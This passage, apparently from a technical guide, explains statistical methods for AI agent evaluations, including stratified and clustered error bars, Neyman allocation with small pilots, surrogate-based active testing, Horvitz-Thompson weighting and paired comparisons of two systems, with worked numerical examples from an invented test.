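Here ρ is the intraclass correlation within the stratum and B is the number of trials per family. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) uses the same approach to measure how accurately software matches names in text to database entries. It averages the accuracy of sampled clusters in each stratum and adds up the weighted averages and their variances.

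Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.1 among routine families and 0.2 among hard ones. The design effects are 1.9 and 2.8. These are the standard errors in percentage points:

| Weights | Independent trials | Clustered by family |
|---|---|---|
| Half routine, half hard | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| 90% routine, 10% hard | 2.0 | 2.8 |

With the 90% weight, the 95% interval runs from 86.5% to 97.5%.

With equal weights, treating the two conditions as strata reduces the clustered standard error from 5.4 points to 4.3. The earlier calculation treated the 20 families as one sample with an intraclass correlation of 0.30, which put the variance between families at 0.048. The gap between the two conditions accounts for 0.0225 of that variance, but it does not contribute to the standard error because the evaluators fixed the number of families in each condition. The remaining variation between families matches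 the correlations of 0.1 and 0.2.

This calculation assumes that each family appears in only one condition. If the evaluators had tested every family under both, awkward spreadsheets might worsen a family's results in both, and the two averages would no longer be independent. The evaluators would then need to compute one weighted score per family, 0.9 times its routine rate plus 0.1 times its hard rate, and calculate the standard error from the spread of those scores.

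#### Degrees of freedom when one stratum dominates

The rule of thumb for degrees of freedom, clusters minus strata, gives 20 − 2 = 18. That is too many for the weighted score. The routine condition contributes 92% of the variance, so the precision of the standard error depends almost entirely on the ten routine families. Satterthwaite's approximation takes this into account. If v is a stratum's contribution to the variance and m its number of clusters:

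degrees of freedom = (Σ v)² / Σ [v²/(m − 1)]

This formula gives the invented test 10.6 degrees of freedom. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.21, and the interval becomes 85.8% to 98.2%. A Wilson interval with the same corrections runs from 83.5% to 96.3% and is the safer choice when the score is this close to 100%.

The rule of thumb fails badly if the dominant stratum has very few clusters. With three routine families and 17 hard ones, the rule would still give 18 degrees of freedom, while Satterthwaite's formula would give about two and therefore a multiplier above 4.

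### Weighting after the fact

Evaluators who did not set quotas can still weight the results after the test, a method statisticians call post-stratification. Suppose they had drawn 200 jobs at random from real use, and 26 were hard instead of the expected 20. The agent succeeded in 165 of the 174 routine jobs and 17 of the 26 hard ones. Its raw success rate is 91.0%, but if the evaluators know that 10% of all jobs are hard, they can weight the two rates by 0.9 and 0.1 and report 91.9%. This removes the error from drawing too many hard jobs.

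*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses post-stratification to estimate how much of the web is AI-generated. It explicitly assumes that the researchers know how many pages each category contains and that the pages they sampled from each category are representative of the rest of it.

The second assumption is harder to satisfy in AI evaluations. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), which estimates how accurate competing classifiers will be in deployment, calls it a "transport assumption". For the invented test, it requires the evaluators' routine jobs to be as difficult, on average, as the routine jobs users bring. If the agent's real success rate on routine jobs were 90% instead of 95%, the weighted score would be 4.5 points too high. An error of the same size on hard jobs would shift the score by half a point. Evaluators should therefore spend most of their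 effort checking how realistic the heavily weighted stratum is.

Post-stratification can also repair a test that has lost some trials. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrites benchmark prompts in different writing styles and drops the rewrites that fail a check for preserving the original meaning. Harder prompts can fail this check more often, which leaves the new test too easy. The paper groups the original prompts by difficulty and weights each group by its share of the original benchmark. This works only if the surviving prompts in each group are as hard as the dropped ones.

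They measure difficulty by the average score of all the models they test, so that a prompt does not count as hard just because one model struggles with it. Defining strata by the results of the system under test would be a serious mistake. If the evaluators called every job the agent failed "hard" and every other job "routine", the success rates would be 0% and 100%, so the variance inside each stratum would be zero, which would make the standard error zero too. Ekman also warns against basing strata on the quantity being estimated, and avoids the problem by using measurements from an earlier processor.

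### Uncertain and disputed weights

So far, the 90% weight has been exact. Usually it is an estimate. If the evaluators got it by classifying a random sample of M real jobs, the variance of the score has an extra term, which Ekman gives for strata sized from a preliminary sample:

extra variance = (1/M) × Σ W × (ȳ − score)²

The sum is the variance between strata, so differences between strata, which had dropped out of the error, add to it again when the weights are uncertain. In the invented test, the sum is 0.0081. The clustered standard error rises from 2.8 to only 3.0 points with 100 classified jobs, and to 3.5 with 20. Classifying jobs is often much cheaper than running and scoring them, so evaluators can usually classify enough to make this term negligible. Fisch and colleagues treat their weights as known for this reason.

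More data cannot settle a disagreement about which population matters. One company may use the agent for 95% routine work and another for 80%. The evaluators can then report how the score depends on the weight:

| Routine share of real use | Weighted score | 95% interval, clustered by family |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.0% | 71.6% to 88.4% |
| 70% | 86.0% | 79.8% to 92.2% |
| 80% | 89.0% | 83.3% to 94.7% |
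| 90% | 92.0% | 86.5% to 97.5% |
| 95% | 93.5% | 87.9% to 99.1% |

For simplicity, the table uses a multiplier of 1.96. The score rises by 3 points for every 10-point increase in the routine share, because the two success rates are 30 points apart. If everyone agrees that the share lies between 80% and 95%, the evaluators can report the lowest and highest limits in that part of the table, a range from 83.3% to 99.1%.

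They may only need to show that the agent succeeds more than 80% of the time under every plausible mix. The score changes linearly with the weight, so its lowest value is at one end of the range, and they need to check only the two ends. The lower limits there are 83.3% and 87.9%, both above 80%. They don't need a stricter threshold for making two checks, because if the claim is false, the true score is 80% or less at one or both ends, and the agent would have to pass the check there by luck. Hait uses this reasoning to show that one system is better than another across a whole set of target mixes.

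Changing the weights can alter the size of a difference without changing a ranking. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compares language models with people in an experiment about affordable housing. The researchers had planned to give every group of respondents equal weight, then repeated the analysis with weights that matched the groups' actual sizes. The difference between homeowners and renters went from −0.285 to −0.298 for people, and from −0.242 to −0.185 for a Qwen model. Qwen remained the model closest to the human result, but the gap grew from 0.044 to 0.114. Because the researchers chose the second set of weights after the fact, they treat it only as a robustness check. Evaluators who try several weightings and publish the most flattering one bias the score, and the error bar does not show that bias.

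Some conditions may not appear in the test. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* handles unchecked outputs by assuming first that they are all wrong, then that they are all right. If 5% of real jobs were in a language the evaluators had never tested, and the 92% applied to the other 95%, the overall score could be anywhere between 87.4% and 92.4%. This range is in addition to the sampling error, and more trials in the tested conditions would not narrow it.

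### Strata with one trial or no failures

The stratified variance needs an estimate of the variance inside every stratum, which a single trial can't provide. Survey statisticians get around this by collapsing strata, which means pairing strata they expect to be similar and treating the two scores as if they came from the same stratum. The sample variance of two scores is half their squared difference. (The formula in Ekman has a quarter instead of a half, which makes the variance half as large as it should be when the paired strata are alike.) If the evaluators choose the pairs before they see the scores, real differences between the paired strata make the estimate too large on average, so the interval tends to be too wide. If they pair strata because the scores turned out to be similar, the interval will be too narrow. The method also leaves few degrees of freedom, ten for 20 strata.

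A stratum with many trials and no failures causes a less obvious problem, because the formula still produces an answer. Suppose all 100 routine trials had succeeded. Even if we treat the trials as independent, the estimated variance in that condition would be zero, and the weighted score would be 96.5% with an interval of 95.6% to 97.4%. That interval would reflect only the uncertainty from the hard jobs, which make up a tenth of the weight. Yet 100 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.6% by the Clopper-Pearson method, and a failure rate that high would lower the weighted score to about 93%.

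One remedy is to compute a separate interval for each condition and combine the limits. With two conditions, each interval needs 97.5% confidence for the combination to have at least 95%. A Clopper-Pearson interval for the routine jobs and a Wilson interval for the hard ones give a combined interval of 91.5% to 97.5%. This is conservative, because the score would reach the lower end only if both conditions were at their lower limits at the same time. The excess width grows with the number of conditions, and Hait calculates that for J similar conditions the combined interval is at least √J times as wide as a single pooled interval.

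*CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, uses a bound that needs no estimate of the variance. For independent scores between 0 and 1, the 95% version is:

margin = √(ln(40)/2 × Σ W²/n)

The bound is valid for any distribution of scores, but it is wide. For the invented test, the margin is 12.3 points, about three times the 4.0 points from the ordinary stratified formula. The bound is most useful for checking an interval that looks suspiciously narrow.

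None of these figures accounts for clustering. If every trial in the ten routine families succeeded, a cautious evaluator would count each family as one success, as in the previous section. With ten successes out of ten, the lower limit for routine jobs would drop to about 69%. The weighted score would be almost as uncertain, because the routine condition carries 90% of the weight.

#### Merging strata

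Evaluators who have many strata with little data in each can merge some of them. In one test by Liu and colleagues with a budget of 100 labels, dividing each of four groups into ten strata left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each. Using five strata per group gave a smaller error.

Merging strata widens the interval because differences between them count as error again. It can also bias the score if the evaluators sampled the merged strata at different rates. For example, merging the routine and hard conditions would bring back the 80% score, since half of the trials in the merged stratum are hard. Evaluators can safely merge strata that have the same success rate, or strata in which they ran trials in proportion to the weights.

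The stratified bootstrap in tidymodels, a collection of packages for the programming language R, automatically pools strata that hold less than 10% of the data. This rule depends only on size, so it could combine a rare dangerous condition with a rare harmless one.

### Resampling trials within tasks, or resampling the tasks

Evaluators who bootstrap a score must decide whether to keep the tasks fixed. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) made the stratified bootstrap well known in AI with *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They studied algorithms that learn to play 26 Atari video games. Training was expensive, so most papers reported only three or five training runs per game, often without error bars. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game and found that reliably comparing median scores could take 50 to 100 runs.

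Their bootstrap treats the games as strata, so every resample includes all 26 games and only the runs vary. It draws, with replacement, as many runs of each game as the researchers originally made, then computes the combined score. In their tests, these intervals had good coverage with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. The (m − 1)/m bias of the cluster bootstrap explains at least part of this. Resampling three runs reproduces, on average, only two thirds of the variance of an average score, which makes the standard error about 18% too small. With one run per game, every resample would be identical and the interval would have no width.

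For algorithms with only one or two runs per game, Agarwal and colleagues suggest resampling the games as well. On a set of 55 Atari games, this produced much wider intervals, because some games are far harder for the algorithms than others. They note that these intervals are for a different quantity, how well an algorithm would do on another set of tasks. Resampling the games does not make up for the missing runs, because a single run per game gives no evidence of how much an algorithm's score on those same games would change with retraining.

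The evaluators in the invented test have the same choice. They can keep the 20 families fixed and resample the ten trials in each, or resample whole families within each condition. The table gives the standard errors these methods are meant to estimate, in percentage points. With ten trials per family and ten families per condition, either bootstrap would give a standard error about 5% too small unless the evaluators correct for the bias.

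| What the evaluators resample | What the score describes | Equal weights | 90% routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials within each family | These 20 families | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Families within each condition | Other families under the same conditions | 4.3 | 2.8 |

Both methods keep ten routine and ten hard families in every resample. If the evaluators resampled from all 20 families together, the number of hard families would vary between resamples, and the standard error for equal weights would go back up to about 5.4 points.

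*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends bootstrap intervals for scores combined across tasks, citing Agarwal and colleagues. Researchers who follow this advice should state whether they resampled the runs or the tasks, because a reader cannot tell from the interval alone.

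## Dividing a limited number of trials between conditions

The weights of 90% and 10% determine what the invented test's score measures, but the evaluators can still choose how many trials to run in each condition. They ran 100 in each, though a different split of the same 200 trials would have given a smaller standard error. The calculations below treat trials as independent except where task families are mentioned.

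### Neyman allocation

A stratum with weight W, true standard deviation σ and n trials contributes W²σ²/n to the variance of the weighted score. One more trial there lowers the contribution by:

W²σ²/n − W²σ²/(n + 1) = W²σ²/[n(n + 1)]

At 100 trials per condition, an extra routine trial lowers the variance 17 times as much as an extra hard one. Hard results vary more, but the routine condition has nine times the weight, and the formula squares the weight. The evaluators should therefore move trials from hard jobs to routine ones until an extra trial is worth the same in both. The gain is roughly (Wσ/n)², so this happens when n is proportional to Wσ:

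trials in a stratum = total trials × Wσ / Σ Wσ

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman. The formula usually gives fractions of a trial. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) shows that assigning trials one at a time, each to the stratum with the largest gain, produces the best whole-number split. This works because each additional trial in a stratum brings a smaller gain than the one before, so the procedure always takes the largest gains first.

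In the invented test, Wσ is 0.9 × 0.218 = 0.196 for routine jobs and 0.1 × 0.477 = 0.048 for hard ones, so routine jobs should get 80% of the trials.

| Design | Routine trials | Hard trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 0.0202 |
| Proportional to real use | 180 | 20 | 0.0181 |
| Neyman | 161 | 39 | 0.0172 |

With Neyman allocation, 146 trials would match the precision of the original 200. Most of that reduction comes from proportional allocation, which cuts the variance by 20%. Neyman allocation then cuts it by another 9%. In general, switching from proportional to Neyman allocation lowers the variance by Σ W(σ − average σ)²/n, where n is the total number of trials and the average is weighted by W. This reduction is small unless standard deviations differ a lot between strata, and for pass-or-fail scores they often don't. The standard deviation is 0.5 at a success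 rate of 50%, 0.4 at 80% and 0.3 at 90%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* found the same pattern when it estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on a large multiple-choice test from 200 human-checked answers. The root mean squared error was 4.56 percentage points when each confidence group got an equal number of checks, 2.46 with proportional allocation, and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations. A simple random sample of 200 answers would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so stratifying and then splitting the checks equally was much worse than not stratifying. GPT-5.5 gave most of its answers similar confidence, so the equal split used many checks on groups that hardly affected the overall accuracy.

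If trials differ in cost, evaluators should divide Wσ by the square root of the cost of one trial. If a trial of a hard job costs four times as much as a trial of a routine one, the ratio of hard to routine trials is then half what it would be if they cost the same.

When trials come in families, the evaluators should divide the families between conditions, using the standard deviation of the family success rates for σ. With ten trials per family and the intraclass correlations assumed earlier (0.1 for routine families and 0.2 for hard ones), the best split of 20 families is 15 routine and five hard, which reduces the standard error from 2.8 to 2.5 points.

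### How a small pilot breaks the formula

Neyman allocation requires the true standard deviations, which evaluators don't know before the test. They can estimate them with a small pilot and divide the remaining trials accordingly.

Suppose the evaluators start with ten trials in each condition. An agent that succeeds at 95% of routine jobs has a 60% chance of passing all ten routine trials (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If it does, the estimated variance of the routine condition is zero, so the formula assigns all 180 remaining trials to hard jobs. The evaluators would then report a weighted score of about 96.5%, with an interval from 95.8% to 97.2%, although the true score is 92%.

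The other 40% of pilots contain at least one routine failure. After exactly one, the formula would assign about 170 of the 200 trials to routine jobs, which is close to ideal. These pilots don't offset the error from the rest, because the additional routine trials correct an estimate that started too low, while pilots with no routine failures leave the estimated routine success rate at 100%. Averaged over all pilots, the weighted score would be about 2.5 points too high.

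A larger pilot can fix this, but it takes many trials. Twenty routine trials would still contain no failures 36% of the time, and reducing that chance to below 5% requires 59.

### Protecting the allocation from a lucky pilot

The simplest protection is a minimum quota. If the evaluators guarantee the routine condition 90 trials, half its proportional share, the most lopsided result is 90 routine and 110 hard trials. That split has a standard error of 2.1 points, only slightly larger than the original test's.

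Evaluators can also smooth the estimated variances. Suppose the pilot had ten successes in ten routine trials and six in ten hard ones. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each condition gives success rates of 11/12 and 7/12, and the formula then assigns 167 trials to routine jobs and 33 to hard ones. That split gives a standard error of 1.73 points, almost the same as the ideal split's 1.72.

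Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, use a more elaborate form of smoothing to decide how often to repeat each question in a benchmark. They treat each question as a stratum and first run every question the same number of times. They then fit a beta-binomial model like the one described earlier, with the questions as clusters. They use it to estimate the variance of each question's answers from the results for that question and for the whole benchmark. This estimate stays above zero even for a question with only successes.

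The method was tested on six Qwen models and 18 groups of questions, using 1,024 stored answers per question from each model. It reduced the variance of the score by an average of 12.8% with eight answers per question and 33.6% with 64, compared with repeating every question equally often. An allocation based on the true success rates would have reduced the variance by about 60% in both cases.

These percentages apply only to the score on a fixed set of questions. In Miller's example with eight answers per question, cutting the answer variance by 12.8% would lower the total variance by less than 3% if the claim were about new questions.

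#### Posterior sampling

Morikawa and colleagues avoid committing to one estimate of the variance. After a pilot with at least two trials per stratum, TS-Neyman repeats these steps for every new trial:

1. For each stratum, draw a plausible value of the variance at random from a distribution based on the results so far.
2. Put the drawn value in place of σ² in the formula for the gain, W²σ²/[n(n + 1)].
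3. Run the next trial in the stratum with the largest gain, and update that stratum's distribution.

This is a form of Thompson sampling, a method for making decisions while learning about the options. A stratum with few trials has a wide distribution over its possible variance, so it sometimes gets a high draw and is given another trial. As results accumulate, the distribution narrows around the true variance. Morikawa and colleagues prove that the shares of trials converge to Neyman allocation.

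The random draw in the first step is:

[ν₀s₀² + (n − 1)s²] / (random value from a chi-squared distribution with ν₀ + n − 1 degrees of freedom)

Here s² is the observed variance, s₀² is a starting guess and ν₀ is the number of observations the guess is worth. With a guess of 0.16 worth two observations, ten successes in ten routine trials typically produce a draw of about 0.03, compared with a true variance of 0.0475. If six of ten hard trials succeed, the routine condition's gain would usually still be about ten times as large as the hard condition's because of its weight, so the routine condition would get the next trial. The formula with the raw pilot variance would give it no trials.

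Morikawa and colleagues compared allocation rules on a simulated population with five strata and error rates from 2% to 35%. They also compared them on a classifier's real predictions on online comments, grouped into strata by the classifier's confidence. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a multiple of the error with true Neyman allocation, over budgets from 100 to 2,000 trials. "Plug-in" methods treat the observed variances as the true ones.

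| Method | Simulated errors | Comment classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Plug-in, one split after a pilot | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Plug-in, updated after every trial | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |

On the comment data, both plug-in methods fell further behind with every increase in the budget. A stratum that looks constant in the pilot gets almost no more trials however large the budget, so the error from that stratum remains while the other methods' errors shrink. Of 2,000 labels, true Neyman allocation gave 703 to the comments on which the classifier was least confident, TS-Neyman gave 695, and the plug-in method that updates after every trial gave 1,506.

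This failure mostly affects pass-or-fail scores, because five passes in a row are common but five scores on a continuous scale are almost never identical. In a separate simulation with normally distributed scores, the plug-in method that updates after every trial had 1.68 times the ideal error when the pilot had two observations per stratum, but matched the ideal when it had five.

TS-Neyman's advantage over equal allocation is less certain than its advantage over the plug-in methods. On the comment data, it reduced the mean squared error by roughly 7% to 14%, based on 500 repetitions. If the errors are roughly normal and the methods used independent samples, chance alone moves each ratio in the table's last column by about 9%. That variation would also explain why TS-Neyman appeared to beat the ideal allocation, with a ratio of 0.90. The advantage over equal allocation appeared at all six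 budgets, so it is probably real. TS-Neyman also requires evaluators to score each trial before starting the next, which is impractical when trials take hours or run in parallel.

### Intervals after a pilot

An allocation that gives a good estimate of the score can still make the confidence interval inaccurate. The number of later trials in a stratum depends on the pilot results, so evaluators cannot simply average all the trials and use the ordinary standard error.

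Liu, Zou and colleagues measured how setting quotas from a pilot affects confidence intervals for 19 question-answering systems. They had 250 human labels per system and used a fifth of them for the pilot. Their rule deliberately dampened the differences between strata, and it reverted to proportional allocation whenever an estimated standard deviation was zero. Even so, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system. When they set the quotas before seeing any human labels, using only automatic scores, coverage was 94% to 95%.

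They also tried an unbiased way of combining the labels, which counts the pilot items as known and uses only the later labels to estimate the rest of the stratum. Its mean squared error was higher than plain proportional sampling's for all 19 systems, because it gives the pilot labels too little weight. Shen and colleagues keep their estimate unbiased by fixing the relative weight of pilot and later answers in advance. Quotas fixed in advance seem the better choice for evaluators who need a trustworthy interval and can run only a few hundred trials.

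### Using a smaller model to set the quotas

Evaluators can fix quotas in advance without a pilot if they can easily estimate where results will vary. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gets this estimate from a smaller surrogate model, which answers every question before people grade any of the larger model's answers. "Active testing" means choosing which items to label so that a few labels give a good estimate of the full score.

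The surrogate answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum. The rest go into four equal-sized strata by semantic entropy, a measure of how widely the answers differ in meaning. For each stratum, the method calculates p, the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one, and uses √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75 in place of σ in Neyman's formula. People then grade a random sample of the larger model's answers in each stratum.

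The constant 0.75 limits how much the sampling rate varies between strata. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the rate in the most uncertain stratum is at most 1.67 times the rate in the most certain one. If the surrogate is confident about questions that the larger model gets wrong, those questions still get a reasonable number of labels.

One comparison used a 3,000-question test of academic knowledge, with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model as the surrogate for a 9-billion-parameter one. The table gives the mean squared error as a percentage of the error from simple random sampling, averaged over budgets from 50 to 800 labels. All four methods use the same strata.

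| Allocation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Based on the surrogate | 83.7% |
| Based on the true standard deviations | 82.8% |

Reducing the mean squared error by 16.3% makes the error bar only about 8.5% narrower, so a margin of 4 points would become 3.7. About half of the improvement comes from the strata and half from the allocation. Better surrogates could not add much here, since even using the true standard deviations reduces the mean squared error by only 17%.

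Results at any single budget are also noisy. With 100 labels, the surrogate method appeared to beat the allocation based on the true standard deviations (80.7% versus 85.7%). Each percentage comes from 3,000 simulated samples and has a standard error of about 3 points if errors are roughly normal, so chance could easily produce that gap.

Across four benchmarks, the method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same error. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it needed 22 labels instead of 30. The surrogate must first answer every question in the pool ten times. That extra work is worthwhile when several experts have to check each answer, but hardly so when a program can grade them.

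A proxy can also make the estimate worse. Liu, Zou and colleagues set quotas from an automatic rater's confidence and compared them with proportional quotas. The mean squared error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by up to 50%, and rose for the other six, by up to 72%. For the system with the largest increase, the rater was almost certain that the answers in its top stratum were good, so the rule cut that stratum's quota from 25 labels to five, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. When they artificially made the raters more confident, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests. A proxy helps only if it identifies where human ratings vary, which even a rater that is accurate overall may fail to do.

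### Unequal selection probabilities

Some methods give every item its own chance of selection instead of setting quotas for strata. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, from a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, corrects for the unequal chances. If item i has score y and a known selection probability π, and the pool has N items:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ y/π

Each item contributes y/π to the sum if it is selected, which happens with probability π, and nothing otherwise. It therefore contributes y on average, so the estimate is unbiased.

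Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 jobs and evaluators check some of them to estimate the failure rate. An automatic filter marks 200 jobs as suspicious. The evaluators check each suspicious job with probability 1/2 and each of the other 800 with probability 1/8, for about 200 checks in total. If 84 of the suspicious jobs and 16 of the others are failures, the true failure rate is 10%. The checks would find about 42 failures among the suspicious jobs and 2 among the others, so the raw failure rate among the checked jobs would be about 44/200, or 22%. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate counts each detected failure twice if the job was marked suspicious and eight times otherwise, which gives about (84 + 16)/1,000, or 10%.

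If the evaluators select each job independently, the variance of the estimate is (1/N²) × Σ y²(1 − π)/π, now summed over the whole pool. Each suspicious failure adds 1 to the sum and each of the other failures adds 7, for a total of 84 + 112 = 196. Dividing by 1,000² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

Now suppose the filter rated one of the 16 failures as almost certainly a success and gave it a selection probability of 1/1,000. That job adds 999 to the sum instead of 7, which raises the standard error to 3.4 points. In 999 evaluations out of 1,000, the evaluators miss the job and their estimate is about 0.1 points too low on average. In the remaining one, they select it and it counts as 1,000 failures, so the estimate jumps to about 110%. Evaluators who miss the job also calculate a standard error that leaves out its contribution, because they use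 only the jobs they selected.

Setting a minimum selection probability prevents this. With a minimum of 1/20, the same job adds 19 to the sum, and the standard error is back to 1.4 points.

When evaluators draw n items at random from a stratum of N, each item has probability n/N of being selected, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator reduces to the stratified estimator. The evaluators' quotas then determine the largest weight. Liu, Liu and colleagues first tried an older method that weights individual items, with two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty. Neither version beat simple random sampling on any of the four benchmarks. They attribute this to large weights on questions where the surrogate was confident and the larger model was not, so they switched to strata.

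### Adding automatic ratings to the estimate

Automatic ratings can also enter the score itself. An automatic rater can grade thousands of answers cheaply but may be systematically too generous or too harsh. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human ratings to measure that bias and subtracts it. Fisch and colleagues made a separate correction for each stratum in 2024. For an average score, their estimator is:

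estimate = Σ W × [λ × (average automatic rating of many items) + average of (human rating − λ × automatic rating)]

The second average covers only the items that people rated. The number λ is the weight given to the automatic ratings. When λ = 0, they have no effect, which leaves the stratified estimator. The best λ is close to the slope of a regression of human ratings on automatic ones within the stratum.

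Suppose an automatic rater grades 1,000 routine and 1,000 hard jobs in the invented test, people grade 50 of each, and λ is 1.

| Condition | Automatic pass rate, 1,000 jobs | Automatic pass rate, 50 jobs | Human pass rate, same 50 jobs | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 97% | 98% | 96% | 95% |
| Hard | 75% | 72% | 60% | 63% |

The automatic rater scores routine jobs 2 points too high and hard jobs 12 points too high. Routine jobs make up 90% of real use and hard jobs 10%, so the weighted bias is 3 points, and subtracting it from the weighted automatic score of 94.8% gives 91.8%. If the evaluators pooled the 100 human ratings instead, they would subtract an average bias of 7 points and get 87.8%. This is too low because hard jobs make up half of the human sample.

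Neyman allocation still applies, but σ becomes the standard deviation of the difference between the human rating and λ times the automatic rating. More human ratings should therefore go to the conditions where the automatic rater's errors vary most, and few are needed where its bias is constant, even if that bias is large.

On 2,727 summaries in several languages, Fisch and colleagues found that this method gave about as precise an estimate with 300 human ratings as 600 gave without automatic ratings or strata. This improvement combines the gains from sampling within strata and from correcting the estimate.

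Liu, Zou and colleagues separated the effect of the correction from that of the strata by giving the baseline the same strata. In eight tests on preference data with no score-based strata, a fitted correction reduced the mean squared error by 5% to 38%. With ten strata, the same kind of correction increased the error by 3% to 9%, because each stratum's slope had to be estimated from few labels. Even the best possible slopes, calculated from all the human ratings, would have reduced the error by only 1% to 5% across the preference data and the 19 question-answering systems.

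The strata and the correction both use the automatic scores. Items in the same stratum have similar scores, so the scores can explain little of the remaining variation in human ratings. Much of the saving reported in 2024 may therefore have come from the strata, although the 2026 tests did not use the same summaries. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within score-based strata and a plain weighted average of the human ratings. A correction is more useful if people have already rated a random sample, or if there are too few labels for more than a couple of strata.

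### The best allocation for the score can starve the hard cases

Neyman allocation minimizes the error of the overall score. Evaluators often also want to know why the agent fails, and most of its failures may be in a condition with little weight. The last column of this table assumes that a particular fault makes 5% of hard trials fail.

| Routine / hard trials | Standard error of overall score | Standard error of hard score | Expected hard failures | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
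|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 2.0 points | 4.8 points | 35 | 99% |
| 130 / 70 | 1.8 points | 5.7 points | 24.5 | 97% |
| 161 / 39 | 1.7 points | 7.6 points | 14 | 86% |
| 180 / 20 | 1.8 points | 10.7 points | 7 | 64% |

The conflict gets worse as the hard condition becomes rarer. If hard jobs made up 1% of real use, Neyman allocation would give them four of the 200 trials, far too few to investigate a failure that might be rare but dangerous. Morikawa and colleagues warn of this risk for small groups that matter for fairness or safety. They recommend setting minimum quotas and publishing the number of trials in each stratum.

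Precise scores for individual systems don't guarantee a good ranking either. In Liu, Zou and colleagues' tests with 100 labels per system, quotas based on the automatic rater's confidence led to the wrong choice of best system 14% of the time, compared with 10% for proportional quotas. With 250 labels, proportional quotas still led to the right choice more often, even though confidence-based quotas gave more accurate scores for 13 of the 19 systems.

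In the invented test, the compromise barely increases the standard error, which changes slowly near its minimum. A split of 130 routine trials and 70 hard ones estimates the overall score as precisely as proportional allocation does, and it gives the evaluators more than three times as many hard failures to study. They could also start from the rarest fault they need to detect. To have a 90% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of hard trials, they need 45 hard trials. Using the other 155 trials for routine jobs gives a standard error of 1.73 points, compared with 1.72 for Neyman allocation.

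## Comparing two systems when conditions drift or testing stops early

When evaluators compare two systems to choose between them, the number that needs an error bar is the difference between their scores. Suppose an old agent succeeded in 160 of 200 jobs (80%) and a newer one succeeds in 172 of the same 200 (86%).

### Subtracting the scores job by job

If the agents had attempted separate random sets of jobs, their errors would be independent and the variances would add:

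unpaired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If we assume for now that the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.83² + 2.45²), or 3.7 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 6-point gain runs from −1.3 to 13.3, so the new agent might be no better.

But both agents attempted the same jobs, so the evaluators can compare them on each one:

| | New agent succeeds | New agent fails |
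|---|---|---|
| Old agent succeeds | 150 | 10 |
| Old agent fails | 22 | 18 |

Subtracting the old agent's score from the new one's gives +1 for 22 jobs, −1 for 10 and 0 for the other 168. The paired standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. The differences have a variance of 32/200 − 0.06² = 0.156, so the standard error is √(0.156/200), or 2.8 points. The narrower interval now runs from 0.5 to 11.5 points and no longer contains zero.

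The improvement comes from a covariance term that the unpaired formula leaves out:

variance of the difference = [variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B]/n

The covariance is positive when both agents tend to fail the same jobs. Here it is 0.75 − 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.062, and pairing cuts the variance by 44%. If the agents' results were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and pairing would not reduce the variance. If each agent tended to succeed on the jobs the other failed, the covariance would be negative, and the unpaired formula would make the error bar too narrow.

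Miller considers two models whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. He writes that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives a reduction of one half. Each score has variance 1/12 and the covariance is 1/24, so the paired variance is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. Because of this error, he reports that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time at the 5% level takes 969 questions, when it takes about 730 under these assumptions.

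Pairing does not remove the randomness in the models' answers, because one model's luck on a question is unrelated to the other's. Suppose a test has 198 pass-or-fail questions and the models' success rates have the same correlation of 0.5. The smallest difference that a paired test would detect 80% of the time is 12.9 points with one answer per question and 6.8 points with ten. (These figures also correct Miller's slip.)

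Readers who have only two models' published scores can't pair the results question by question, so Miller asks developers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' scores. In his invented example, one model leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions (paired interval +1.2 to +3.8), but trails by 3.1 points on 164 coding questions (−7.2 to +1.0) and by 2.7 on 2,500 multilingual ones (−6.1 to +0.7). Only the mathematics interval excludes zero, so that lead is the only difference that chance does not easily explain.

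### Paired differences in clusters

The 200 jobs still come from 20 task families, and the new agent may have improved at some families more than others. Miller's paired-clustered standard error applies his clustered formula to the differences. Let d be a job's difference minus the average difference:

paired-clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(Σ (sum of d in the cluster)²)

The outer sum runs over all clusters. If the families are the same size, evaluators can instead use the spread of the 20 families' average differences, as they would for a single agent's scores.

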